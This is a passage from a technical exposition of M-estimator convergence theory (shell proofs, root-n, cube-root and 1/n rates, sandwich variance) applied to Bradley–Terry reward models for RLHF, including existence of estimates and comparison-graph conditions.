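Consistency has to be established first because the other conditions only describe the criterion near $\theta_0$. Consistency only required the optimisation error to go to zero, but a root-n rate also requires it to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B, stopping the optimiser 0.0001 above the minimum can move the estimate by about 0.03, which is more than its typical statistical error of 0.023.

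The theorem doesn't give a numerical bound at any particular sample size. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) prefers bounds that hold at every $n$ and show how they worsen as the allowed probability of failure shrinks. These bounds also make it easier to control many estimates at once. Deriving them involves balancing the same two quantities.

### Proof by shells

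The proof divides the parameter space around $\theta_0$ into shells, each twice as wide as the one inside it. *Testing the order of a model* credits Huber with the original idea, often called peeling. Shell $j$ contains the parameters with

$$2^{j-1}\delta_n < d(\theta,\theta_0) \le 2^j\delta_n.$$

Suppose the estimate minimises $L_n$ exactly and falls in shell $j$. Then $L_n(\hat\theta_n) \le L_n(\theta_0)$. But by the curvature condition, the population criterion in this shell exceeds its minimum by at least $c\,4^{j-1}\delta_n^2$. The fluctuation somewhere in the shell must therefore be at least that large. By Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value by the mean divided by that value, this has probability at most

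$$\frac{\phi(2^j\delta_n)}{\sqrt n\;c\,4^{j-1}\delta_n^2} \;\le\; \frac{2^{j\alpha}\,\phi(\delta_n)}{\sqrt n\;c\,4^{j-1}\delta_n^2} \;\le\; \frac{4}{c}\,2^{-j(2-\alpha)}.$$

The first inequality uses the growth condition on $\phi$, and the second uses the definition of $\delta_n$. Since $\alpha < 2$, the bounds form a geometric series. Their sum over all shells beyond the $M$th goes to zero as $M$ increases, whatever the sample size, so the estimate is unlikely to be more than $2^M\delta_n$ from $\theta_0$ when $M$ is large. The curvature and fluctuation conditions may fail for shells far from $\theta_0$, but consistency makes the estimate unlikely to be there.

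The same argument works when the rise isn't quadratic. Duchi (2021), in *Applications of Uniform Central Limit Theorems and Laws of Large Numbers*, lets the population criterion rise like $\delta^\beta$ and the fluctuation bound $\phi(\delta)$ grow like $\delta^\alpha$, with $\alpha < \beta$. Setting $\delta^\alpha/\sqrt n = \delta^\beta$ gives

$$\delta_n = n^{-1/(2(\beta-\alpha))}.$$

A flatter minimum (larger $\beta$) slows convergence if the fluctuations stay the same, which matters for neural networks because their curvature can be singular. Rougher fluctuations (smaller $\alpha$) also slow convergence.

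### Smooth losses and the root-n rate

Suppose a small move in the parameter changes the loss on each observation by at most $F$ times the distance moved, where $F$ may vary between observations but has a finite mean square. If the parameter has finitely many dimensions, the fluctuation bound is then proportional to $\delta$. Solving $\delta = \sqrt n\,\delta^2$ gives $\delta_n = n^{-1/2}$.

The Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(t)$ satisfies this because its slope is always between $-1$ and 0. For a linear reward, $F$ can be the length of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The curvature condition still needs to be checked, and it depends on which pairs annotators compare.

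An M-estimator can converge at the root-n rate even when the loss on each observation has kinks. The sample median, for example, minimises the average of $|x - \theta|$ over the observations. Each term has a corner at $\theta = x$, but the average over a population with a continuous density is smooth. If the density at the median is positive, this population average is quadratic near its minimum, and the sample median converges at the root-n rate.

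### Step-shaped losses and the cube-root rate

Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator uses a loss with a jump. For comparisons with a linear reward, the loss is 1 if the reward model disagrees with the annotator's choice and 0 if it agrees, so the estimator minimises the share of comparisons on which the two disagree. It assumes only that annotators choose the response with the higher reward more than half the time. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) explains that the distribution of the random errors behind people's choices may depend on the features in an unknown and very general way. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the loss, so the estimator fixes the length of the weight vector at 1.

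Two weight vectors separated by a small angle $\delta$ order a pair differently only if the pair's feature difference lies in a wedge between two hyperplanes, and the share of such pairs is proportional to $\delta$. The difference between the two losses is $\pm 1$ inside the wedge and 0 outside it. Its standard deviation is therefore proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so $\phi(\delta)$ is of order $\sqrt\delta$ rather than $\delta$.

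The population criterion still rises quadratically. Pairs in the wedge have nearly equal rewards, so people choose the better response with probability only about $\delta$ above one half. Misordering these pairs adds about $\delta$ per pair to the criterion, and they make up a share $\delta$ of all pairs, so the total increase is about $\delta^2$. Solving $\sqrt\delta = \sqrt n\,\delta^2$ gives $\delta_n = n^{-1/3}$.

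Counting the informative comparisons gives the same answer. About $n\delta$ comparisons fall in the wedge, and each is almost a fair coin flip. Detecting a bias of size $\delta$ in a coin takes about $1/\delta^2$ flips, so we need $n\delta \approx 1/\delta^2$, or $\delta \approx n^{-1/3}$. With a million comparisons, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001.

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved a limit theorem for the maximum score estimator and several others, including the maximum likelihood estimate of a monotone density. Their conditions for maximum score, listed in *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016), require that the errors have median zero given the features, and that both the features and their directions have suitably smooth, bounded densities. Under these conditions, the estimation error multiplied by $n^{1/3}$ converges in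 distribution to a non-normal limit, the point where a Gaussian process with a quadratic drift reaches its maximum.

Standard error bars therefore don't work. Neither does the ordinary bootstrap, which approximates an estimator's variability by refitting it on samples drawn with replacement from the data. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) makes the bootstrap valid by changing the shape of the criterion before refitting. Another option is to smooth the step, as Horowitz proposed in 1992. He found that, in the worst case, no estimator can converge faster than $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$ when the error distribution has $s$ derivatives. With two derivatives, the limit is $n^{-2/5}$.

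Further assumptions can restore the root-n rate. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the step with a smooth function such as the logistic loss and proves that the estimate is root-n consistent with a normal limit. The proof assumes that the choice probability depends on the features only through the true reward difference and crosses one half where this difference is zero, but the probability need not follow the logistic formula. The proof also assumes that, given the true reward difference, the expected value of every other linear combination of the features is proportional to it. Normally distributed features with mean zero satisfy this, but many other distributions don't. Under these conditions, the weights converge to a positive multiple of the true ones, so the estimated reward orders responses correctly, though the sizes of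 its differences may be wrong.

### A jump in the data and the 1/n rate

Suppose graders rate responses of different lengths, and the average rating drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at an unknown length $\theta_0$. Lengths, measured as a fraction of the maximum, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rating $y$ includes random noise. We estimate the cut-off by least squares, with the loss $(y - 1)^2$ for responses no longer than $\theta$ and $y^2$ for longer ones.

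If we misplace the cut-off by a distance $t$, a share $t$ of the responses lies between the true and the estimated cut-off. The error raises the expected loss of each by exactly 1, so the population criterion rises by $t$, which is much steeper than a quadratic when $t$ is small. The fluctuations are of order $\sqrt{t}$, as for maximum score, because only the responses between the two cut-offs contribute to them.

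The rate theorem requires the population criterion to grow quadratically with distance. Here the criterion rises as $t$, so applying the theorem with the ordinary distance $t$ would use only the weaker bound $t \ge t^2$ and again give $n^{-1/3}$. If we measure distance by $d = \sqrt t$ instead, the criterion rises as $d^2$ and the fluctuation bound is proportional to $d$, so the theorem gives $d = n^{-1/2}$. The error in the cut-off is $t = d^2$, which is of order $1/n$.

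With 1,000 responses, neighbouring lengths are about 0.001 apart. Noise may make the estimate put a few responses on the wrong side of the cut-off, but their number doesn't grow with the sample. The error therefore shrinks as fast as the gaps between neighbouring lengths.

The limiting distribution is again not normal. The sample criterion stays constant as the cut-off moves between two neighbouring lengths, so an interval of cut-offs minimises it. *A continuous mapping theorem for the smallest argmax functional* (2011) always takes the smallest. The error multiplied by $n$ then converges to the smallest maximiser of a two-sided compound Poisson process, a random path with jumps at random positions. *Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation* (2020) finds a similar contrast when locating a known pattern in a noisy signal. If the pattern is continuous in a suitable sense,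 the rescaled error converges in distribution to the minimiser of a Gaussian process, and this limit depends on the noise distribution only through constants. If the pattern has jumps, the limit depends heavily on the whole noise distribution.

Both maximum score and the cut-off example have losses that jump as the parameter changes, but maximum score converges more slowly because comparisons near the true boundary are almost coin flips. In the cut-off example, ratings between the true and estimated cut-offs stay just as informative as the two cut-offs get closer. If annotators' probability of choosing a given response jumped from 0.25 to 0.75 as the reward difference changed sign, maximum score would also converge at the rate $1/n$. A later section covers the extreme case, comparisons without any noise.

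The table compares the three cases, measuring distance in the usual way. Excess loss is the population criterion at the estimate minus its minimum.

| | Rise of $L$ at distance $\delta$ | $\phi(\delta)$ | Parameter error | Excess loss | Data needed for a tenth of the parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | $\delta^2$ | $\delta$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1/n$ | 100 times |
| Step-shaped loss | $\delta^2$ | $\sqrt\delta$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 1,000 times |
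| Jump in the data | $\delta$ | $\sqrt\delta$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 10 times |

### Asymptotic normality and the sandwich variance

In the smooth case we can describe the distribution of the error as well as its size. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the sample criterion at $\theta_0$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the population criterion there. The gradient of $L_n$ is zero at the estimate, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

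$$0 = \nabla L_n(\hat\theta_n) \approx g_n + H(\hat\theta_n - \theta_0), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_0) \approx -H^{-1}\sqrt n\,g_n.$$

The gradient $g_n$ is an average of independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt n\,g_n$ is approximately normal with variance $G$, the covariance matrix of the gradient for one observation. As Bates and Cowen-Breen (2024), in *Asymptotic Normality of M-estimators*, derive in this way,

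$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n - \theta_0) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; H^{-1} G H^{-1}\big) \quad\text{in distribution}.$$

A Taylor expansion of the gradient requires a loss with two derivatives, but Duchi presents a theorem that avoids this. The loss has to satisfy the condition with the factor $F$ above and be differentiable at $\theta_0$ for almost every observation. Only the population criterion needs second derivatives, with $H$ positive definite. The optimisation error must also be smaller than order $1/n$, whereas order $1/n$ was enough for the rate. In place of the gradient, one expands the sample criterion itself:

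$$n\big[L_n(\theta_0 + h/\sqrt n) - L_n(\theta_0)\big] = h^\top \sqrt n\,g_n + \tfrac12 h^\top H h + \text{a remainder that goes to zero}.$$

The quadratic on the right has its minimum at $h = -H^{-1}\sqrt n\,g_n$. Since the estimate nearly minimises the left-hand side, it must be close to the corresponding point. For the median, $H = 2f$, where $f$ is the density at the median, and $G = 1$, so the standard error is $1/(2f\sqrt n)$. Han (2018), in *Lecture 3*, proves a similar theorem for general rates and notes that its main condition excludes maximum score. A step-shaped loss fluctuates by about $\sqrt\delta$ at a distance $\delta$, which a linear term can't match.

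$H^{-1}GH^{-1}$ is called the sandwich variance because $G$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. The matrix $G$ measures how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next, and $H$ measures how sharply the population criterion curves at its minimum. The variance increases with gradient noise and decreases with curvature. Calculating it requires both matrices unless the model is correct.

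For the Bradley–Terry model, we can see the cancellation in a single comparison. Let $p$ be the true probability that A wins and $\sigma$ the probability that the model gives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward difference is $-(1-\sigma)$ if A wins and $\sigma$ if B wins, and the second derivative is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ in both cases. The mean squared derivative minus the second derivative is

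$$p(1-\sigma)^2 + (1-p)\sigma^2 - \sigma(1-\sigma) = (p-\sigma)(1-2\sigma).$$

If the model is correct, $p = \sigma$ for every pair, so $G = H$ and the sandwich variance reduces to $H^{-1}$. The same happens in any correctly specified maximum likelihood problem under the usual smoothness conditions.

In the example with two responses, $G = H = 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The variance is $1/0.1875 = 5.33$, so the standard error of the reward difference is $\sqrt{5.33/n} = 2.31/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.23 at $n = 100$ and 0.023 at $n = 10{,}000$. With 100 comparisons and an estimate equal to $\ln 3$, a 95% confidence interval for the reward difference runs from 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.66 to 0.83 that A wins.

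The matrices can differ when the model is wrong. Suppose the reward is a weight $w$ times the number of correct facts in a response. In 90% of comparisons one response has one more correct fact than the other, and in 10% it has three more. Annotators choose the more accurate response 75% of the time in both cases. The model can't fit this pattern, because odds of 3 to 1 for one extra fact would imply odds of 27 to 1 for three. The estimate of $w$ converges to 0.82. With 10,000 comparisons, the formula based on $H$ alone gives a standard error of 0.0197, while the sandwich formula gives 0.0235, about 19% more. Most of the difference comes from the pairs with three extra facts, where the model predicts that annotators choose the more accurate response 92% of the time instead of 75%.

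Buja and others found that in linear regression the two kinds of standard error can differ by any amount, in either direction. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) cautions that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich formula is unlikely to help much. When the model is badly wrong, the sandwich formula gives the right uncertainty about the limit but doesn't make the limit more useful. In the example, a narrow interval around 0.82 describes neither the value of one extra fact ($\ln 3 \approx 1.10$) nor the value of three.

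In practice, one replaces $H$ and $G$ with their sample averages at the estimate. The variance of a reward difference $v^\top\theta$ is then $v^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}v/n$, where $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF lists other quantities that may need error bars, including the probability that one response beats another, a ranking of models and the value of a policy. All of these calculations require $H$ to be invertible, so the developer has to normalise the rewards first.

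### Two meanings of a fast rate

In machine learning, a "fast rate" usually means that the excess loss shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. The parameter error can still shrink at the ordinary $n^{-1/2}$ rate, because the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error near a quadratic minimum. For A and B, the average excess loss is about $0.094 \times 5.33/n$, or $1/(2n)$, in large samples. Between 100 and 10,000 comparisons, it falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, while the typical error in the reward difference falls from 0.23 to 0.023.

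Whether a proof yields the fast or the slow rate depends partly on how carefully it treats the fluctuations. Van der Laan starts from what he calls the basic inequality, which holds for any exact minimiser of the sample criterion:

$$L(\hat\theta_n) - L(\theta_0) \le (L_n - L)(\theta_0) - (L_n-L)(\hat\theta_n).$$

The simplest approach is to bound the right-hand side by its largest value over the whole parameter space. That value is typically of order $n^{-1/2}$ for models that aren't too complex, which gives the slow rate. Combined with the curvature condition, this bound guarantees only that the parameter error is of order $n^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 comparisons, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, ten times the correct order of $n^{-1/2} = 0.01$.

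A localised argument uses the fact that the estimate is already close to $\theta_0$, where the two losses differ little. It relies on the Bernstein condition: the variance of the difference between the losses at $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ is at most a constant times the excess loss at $\theta$. Write $E$ for the excess loss of the estimate. The fluctuation is then of order $\sqrt{E/n}$, and the basic inequality becomes, up to a constant,

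$$E \le \sqrt{E/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le 1/n.$$

For A and B, the variance of the loss difference is exactly $0.1875\,(\delta-\delta^*)^2$ and the excess loss is about half of that, so the constant is about 2. A rigorous argument needs a bound that holds for all parameters at once, because the estimate depends on the data. Van der Laan points out that for large function classes, this requirement usually leads to a rate slower than $1/n$.

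According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), Bartlett and Mendelson showed that the Bernstein condition is sufficient for fast rates with bounded losses, even if the model doesn't contain the best possible prediction rule. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) obtains a $1/n$ rate using a version of the condition that allows several minimisers. This is useful for reward models, where adding a constant to the reward of one minimiser gives another.

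*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of this kind for Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences, summed over the $n$ compared pairs, are at most a constant times $\log(N/\eta)$, where $N$ measures the size of the class of reward functions. For a fixed class, the average squared error is therefore of order $1/n$, and the typical error in a reward difference is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The printed constant, $2e$, appears to be too small, though this doesn't affect the rate. The proof divides by $1/(2e)$, a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function, but because the errors are squared, it should divide by the square of that bound, which makes the constant $4e^2$.

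Constants can matter more than the rate when rewards are far apart. *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) discusses how standard fast-rate proofs for the logistic loss lead to constants that grow exponentially. The curvature of the loss is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which falls from 0.19 at a reward difference of 1.1 to 0.000045 at a difference of 10. For a pair with a true difference of 10, the asymptotic standard error at 10,000 comparisons would be about 1.5, but about 64% of the time the weaker response would win none of them, which makes the estimate infinite. The root-n rate still holds, but the normal approximation only becomes useful at much larger sample sizes.

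Faster-than-root-n estimation is a different property, since it concerns the parameters themselves. Better bounds on the excess loss can't produce it in a smooth problem, where the normal limit shows that the parameter error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. In the cut-off example, the parameter error shrinks like $1/n$ because the average rating jumps at the target. The Bradley–Terry model has no such jump, because the choice probability passes smoothly through one half as the reward difference changes sign.

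## Do the conditions hold for simple Bradley–Terry reward models?

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the comparisons are independent, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, almost all of the classical conditions hold automatically. The main one left to check is that the feature differences between compared items span the feature space, because the data carry no information about the weights along a direction in which no pair differs. The estimate then converges to the true weights at the root-n rate, but the constant in that rate can be very large.

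### Linear rewards

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a vector of $d$ features and let $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They explain that, for a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. The theory therefore covers the case where a developer trains a new last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

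Write $z = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$ for the feature difference in one comparison. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the sample criterion is

$$\nabla^2 L_n(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

The criterion's second derivative along any direction $v$ is an average of $(v^\top z_i)^2$ with positive weights, so it is never negative. The criterion is therefore convex, and the consistency proof for convex criteria applies.

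Because the model is correct, the true weights $\theta_0$ minimise the expected loss on every pair, so they also minimise the population criterion. To see whether they are the only minimiser, take the second derivative of the population criterion at $\theta_0$ in the direction $v$:

$$v^\top H v = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\theta_0^\top z)\big(1-\sigma(\theta_0^\top z)\big)(v^\top z)^2\big].$$

The logistic factor is always positive, so this can only be zero if $v^\top z = 0$ in almost every comparison. Prompt length, for example, causes this because both responses share the same prompt, so the feature difference is always zero. Once the developer drops such features, $H$ is positive definite, so the minimiser is unique and the curvature condition holds.

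The fluctuation condition also holds if the feature differences have a finite mean squared length. Since the model is correct, the estimation error is approximately normal with variance $H^{-1}/n$.

### The estimation bound

Asymptotic normality describes the limit of large samples, whereas Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every sample size. They assume that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the true weight vector has length at most $B$, and they minimise the loss only over weight vectors of length at most $B$. They also require the weights to sum to zero, which is a natural normalisation when every item has its own score but an extra restriction for general features.

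The bound measures error in a norm that depends on the compared pairs. Let $\Sigma_n = \frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. Then

$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta_0\|^2_{\Sigma_n} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta_n-\theta_0)^\top z_i\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared error in the reward differences of the pairs that annotators saw. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta_0\|_{\Sigma_n+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\eta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

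Here $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss within the allowed range of rewards. If the compared pairs cover every direction, one can set $\lambda = 0$, and the typical error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}\,/\gamma$. A hundred times as many features therefore require a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the same error bound. Zhu and colleagues add that a lower-bound argument shows this rate is optimal, and they prove similar bounds for rankings of more than two responses.

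The proof for $\lambda = 0$ is short. Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_n-\theta_0$ and let $g_n$ be the gradient of $L_n$ at $\theta_0$. Between $\theta_0$ and the estimate, the Hessian is at least $\gamma\Sigma_n$, so

$$L_n(\hat\theta_n) \ge L_n(\theta_0) + g_n^\top\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_n}.$$

The left side is no larger than $L_n(\theta_0)$. Therefore $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_n} \le -g_n^\top\Delta$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

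$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_n} \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{g_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}g_n}.$$

The gradient is an average of $n$ independent terms, each equal to a feature difference times a choice error with variance at most $1/4$. The expected value of $g_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}g_n$ is therefore at most $d/(4n)$, so the typical error is at most $\sqrt{d/n}\,/\gamma$.

Rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by as much as $2LB$, so this argument needs $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. The lemma for pairs uses $LB$ instead of $2LB$ in the exponents, which seems to be an error, since the paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs uses $2LB$. The rate in $n$ is the same with either exponent.

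If the pairs annotators see never differ in a particular direction, $\lambda$ has to be positive. Zhu and colleagues suggest making it proportional to $1/n$. The bound then limits the error in that direction only to a multiple of $B$, which already followed from the assumption on the weights.

### What the constants cost

The curvature $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ falls quickly as rewards move apart. The table gives the precision for a single pair when annotators compare it repeatedly.

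| Reward difference | Favourite wins | Curvature | Standard error at 10,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.023 | 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.047 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.12 | 15,000 |

When two responses differ in reward by 5, the weaker one wins about 0.7% of comparisons, and those wins provide almost all the information about the size of the difference. Estimating a difference of 5 takes about thirty times as many comparisons as estimating a difference of 1 to the same precision.

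The estimation bound is more pessimistic because it scales with $1/\gamma$, whereas the asymptotic standard error scales with at most $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Suppose there are 100 features, 10,000 comparisons and rewards between $-2.5$ and 2.5. Then $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.1$ and $1/\gamma = 150$, so the bound only limits the typical error to 15, three times the range of rewards. Lowering this limit to 0.5 would take about nine million comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the asymptotic formula gives a typical error of at most 1.2, or about 0.23 if the rewards in most compared pairs differ by around 1.

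The choice of pairs matters as much as the range of rewards. Suppose 99% of pairs differ by one unit in one feature and 1% differ by one unit in another, and both true weights are 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the first weight has a standard error of 0.023 and the second 0.23. Splitting the comparisons equally would give both a standard error of 0.032.

The norm in the estimation bound hides this problem because it averages over the compared pairs, and the badly estimated weight matters in only 1% of them. Averaged this way, the typical error in the reward difference is also 0.032. If the responses a developer later scores differ mostly in the second feature, the typical error will be closer to 0.23.

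When developers can choose which pairs to send to annotators, Zhu and colleagues suggest picking pairs whose feature difference $z$ makes $z^\top(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)^{-1}z$ as large as possible. In the example, with $\lambda$ close to zero, this quantity is 100 for a pair that differs in the rare feature and about 1 for a pair that differs in the common one.

### Does a finite estimate exist?

Limiting the length of the weight vector guarantees that a minimiser exists. Without a limit or a penalty, separation can leave the loss with no minimiser, even if the compared pairs cover every direction and $H$ is positive definite, as in the earlier example where A wins all five comparisons.

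With many features, separation is likely even at much larger sample sizes. Suppose annotators choose at random and the feature differences are in general position, so that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Then the probability that some weight vector agrees with all $n$ choices equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin flips. With 1,000 features, this probability is about 99% at 1,900 comparisons and about 1.5% at 2,100. When annotators' choices are more predictable, separation remains likely at larger sample sizes.

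In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) object to fixing the problem with a limit or a penalty, because the developer's choice of limit or penalty can then determine the estimate, as it did when everyone preferred A. They derive how many comparisons are enough for the unrestricted estimate to exist and be unique with high probability, for any fixed set of compared pairs that identifies the weights.

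They also split the estimation error into a random term, a systematic bias and a remainder. When A beats B 75% of the time, the reward difference estimated from 100 comparisons is too large by about 0.013 on average, excluding the rare samples with no finite estimate. The standard error is 0.23, so the bias hardly matters here, but it can matter a great deal when there are many parameters.

Some earlier bounds divide by the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix $H$, which amounts to assuming that annotators covered every direction as badly as the worst one. Li and Xu avoid this assumption. Beyond a baseline requirement, the sample size they need for the optimal rate depends on the effective rank of $H^{-1}$, which is roughly the number of poorly covered directions.

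### One score per item

The classical Bradley–Terry model gives each item, such as a response or a chatbot, its own free score instead of computing the score from features. This is a special case of the linear model in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. With $m$ items, the model has $m - 1$ free parameters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparison probabilities.

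We can draw the data as a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that annotators have compared. If the graph has two unconnected parts, the data do not relate the scores in one part to those in the other. Even a connected graph does not guarantee a finite estimate. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) reports that Zermelo and Ford proved that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when the graph is strongly connected by wins, which means that for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

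To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group has never lost to the other. Raising all of its scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss from comparisons within each group and reduces the loss from every comparison between them, so there is no minimum. If there are no comparisons between the groups, the loss stays constant and the minimiser is not unique. Now suppose the condition holds, and let the scores move towards infinity in any direction other than a common shift. Some item's score then falls relative to that of an item it has beaten, so the loss from that comparison grows without limit. The criterion therefore has a finite minimum, and strict convexity makes it unique.

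Sparse data often fail this condition. In the 2008 NFL season, for example, each of the 32 teams met only 13 others, and the Detroit Lions won no games. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, handles such cases by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ of artificial wins in each direction to every pair that has met. In one of his examples, items 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, and so have items 3 and 4, but the only result between the two groups is a win for item 1 over item 4. The estimated score difference between items 1 and 4 is 6.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.7 with $\varepsilon = 1$, while the difference between items 1 and 2 falls only from 0.69 to 0.41.

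Yan obtained the same ranking of the four items for all six values of $\varepsilon$ that he tried. An earlier method added $\varepsilon$ to every pair, including pairs that had never been compared. In the same example, it ranked item 2 above item 4 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but below it for $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Giving every response its own free score would not work for data like InstructGPT's. If one contractor ranks the responses to a prompt, the top response wins all its comparisons and the bottom one loses all of its own, so the comparison graph cannot be strongly connected. Responses to different prompts are never compared. Reward models can be fitted to such data only because they share parameters across responses.

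### How many comparisons are enough?

The strong-connection condition can only be checked after the results are in. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that depends on the true scores and on the planned comparisons. Let $\lambda_2(H)$ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, the smallest being zero because of the common shift. If

$$\lambda_2(H) \ge \frac{2\log m}{n},$$

then the probability that no finite estimate exists is at most $2/\sqrt m$.

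Suppose we have 100 items and compare every pair equally often. If all the true scores are equal, the condition requires about 1,800 comparisons, so comparing each of the 4,950 pairs once is more than enough. If the scores spread over a range of 5, 14 comparisons per pair are enough. The theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 20%, although the true probability may be far smaller.

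Their second result bounds the error without assuming any limit on the range of scores. It requires a somewhat larger eigenvalue and measures large errors on a square-root scale, because the logistic loss grows only linearly far from its minimum. The constant in this bound depends on the score gaps between items that annotators compare, whereas earlier bounds depended on the gap between the best and worst items, even if nobody compared them.

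If 100 items have scores spread evenly from $-5$ to 5, and each is compared only with those up to ten places away in the ranking, no compared pair differs by more than about 1. The factor for score gaps in Bong and Rinaldo's bound on the squared error is then about 7, compared with about 500 million in the earlier bound. In their simulations with 100 items and five comparisons per pair, they varied the range of scores and how far apart in the ranking compared items could be. The measured errors followed their bound much more closely than the earlier one.

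Comparing only close neighbours also has a drawback, because the estimated difference between distant items then depends on a long chain of estimates. If we fix the total number of comparisons and choose the band width that minimises their bound, the widest score gap within the band is about 1. This is only a rough guide, since the bound leaves out constants. A developer also has to know roughly how the items rank before choosing close pairs. If the developer learns this from earlier answers, the choice of pairs depends on those answers, so the design is no longer fixed in advance.

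### Resistance between two items

Some score differences are easier to estimate than others. If each comparison is treated as a resistor whose conductance is the curvature of the logistic loss at the true score difference, then the asymptotic variance of the estimated score difference between two items equals the effective resistance between them. This is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between those two items.

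Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of 100. Each pair has a conductance of $100 \times 0.1875 = 18.75$ and a resistance of 0.053. Resistances in series add, so the resistance between A and C is 0.107, and the standard error of their score difference is 0.33. Another 100 comparisons between A and C, of which A wins 90, add a parallel path with a conductance of 9 and reduce the standard error to 0.23.

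The same rules apply to bottlenecks. Suppose annotators compare every pair within each of two groups of 50 items, but make only four comparisons between the groups. Those four comparisons have a total conductance of at most 1, so the standard error of the estimated difference between any two items from different groups is at least 1, no matter how many comparisons are made within the groups.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* turns this picture into a bound for all pairs of items at once. It assumes that the true scores stay within a fixed range and that $\lambda_2$, here the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, grows faster than $(\log m)^2$. The Laplacian adds up $zz^\top$ over all comparisons, and $\lambda_2$, called the spectral gap, is small when the graph nearly falls into two parts. For large $m$, with probability at least $1-m^{-2}$, a unique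 estimate exists and every pair of items $i$ and $j$ satisfies

$$\big|(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(r_i-r_j)\big| \le C\left(\sqrt{R_{ij}\log m}+\frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda_2}\right),$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance and $C$ depends on the range of scores. The first term reflects the random error for the particular pair. The second limits the error from treating the loss as quadratic, and it depends on how well the whole graph hangs together.

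Earlier bounds of this kind either required all items to have similar numbers of comparisons or relied on further conditions that are hard to verify for a given graph. The new bound needs neither. The same paper proves that the error for a pair chosen in advance is asymptotically normal if $\lambda_2^2R_{ij}$ grows faster than $(\log m)^4$. This condition can hold for some pairs in a graph and fail for others.

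### When the number of items grows

Classical M-estimator theory keeps the number of parameters fixed while $n$ grows. With a fixed number of items, a connected graph is enough for consistency if the number of comparisons on every edge goes to infinity. If new items keep arriving, the total number of comparisons can grow without limit while each item has only a few.

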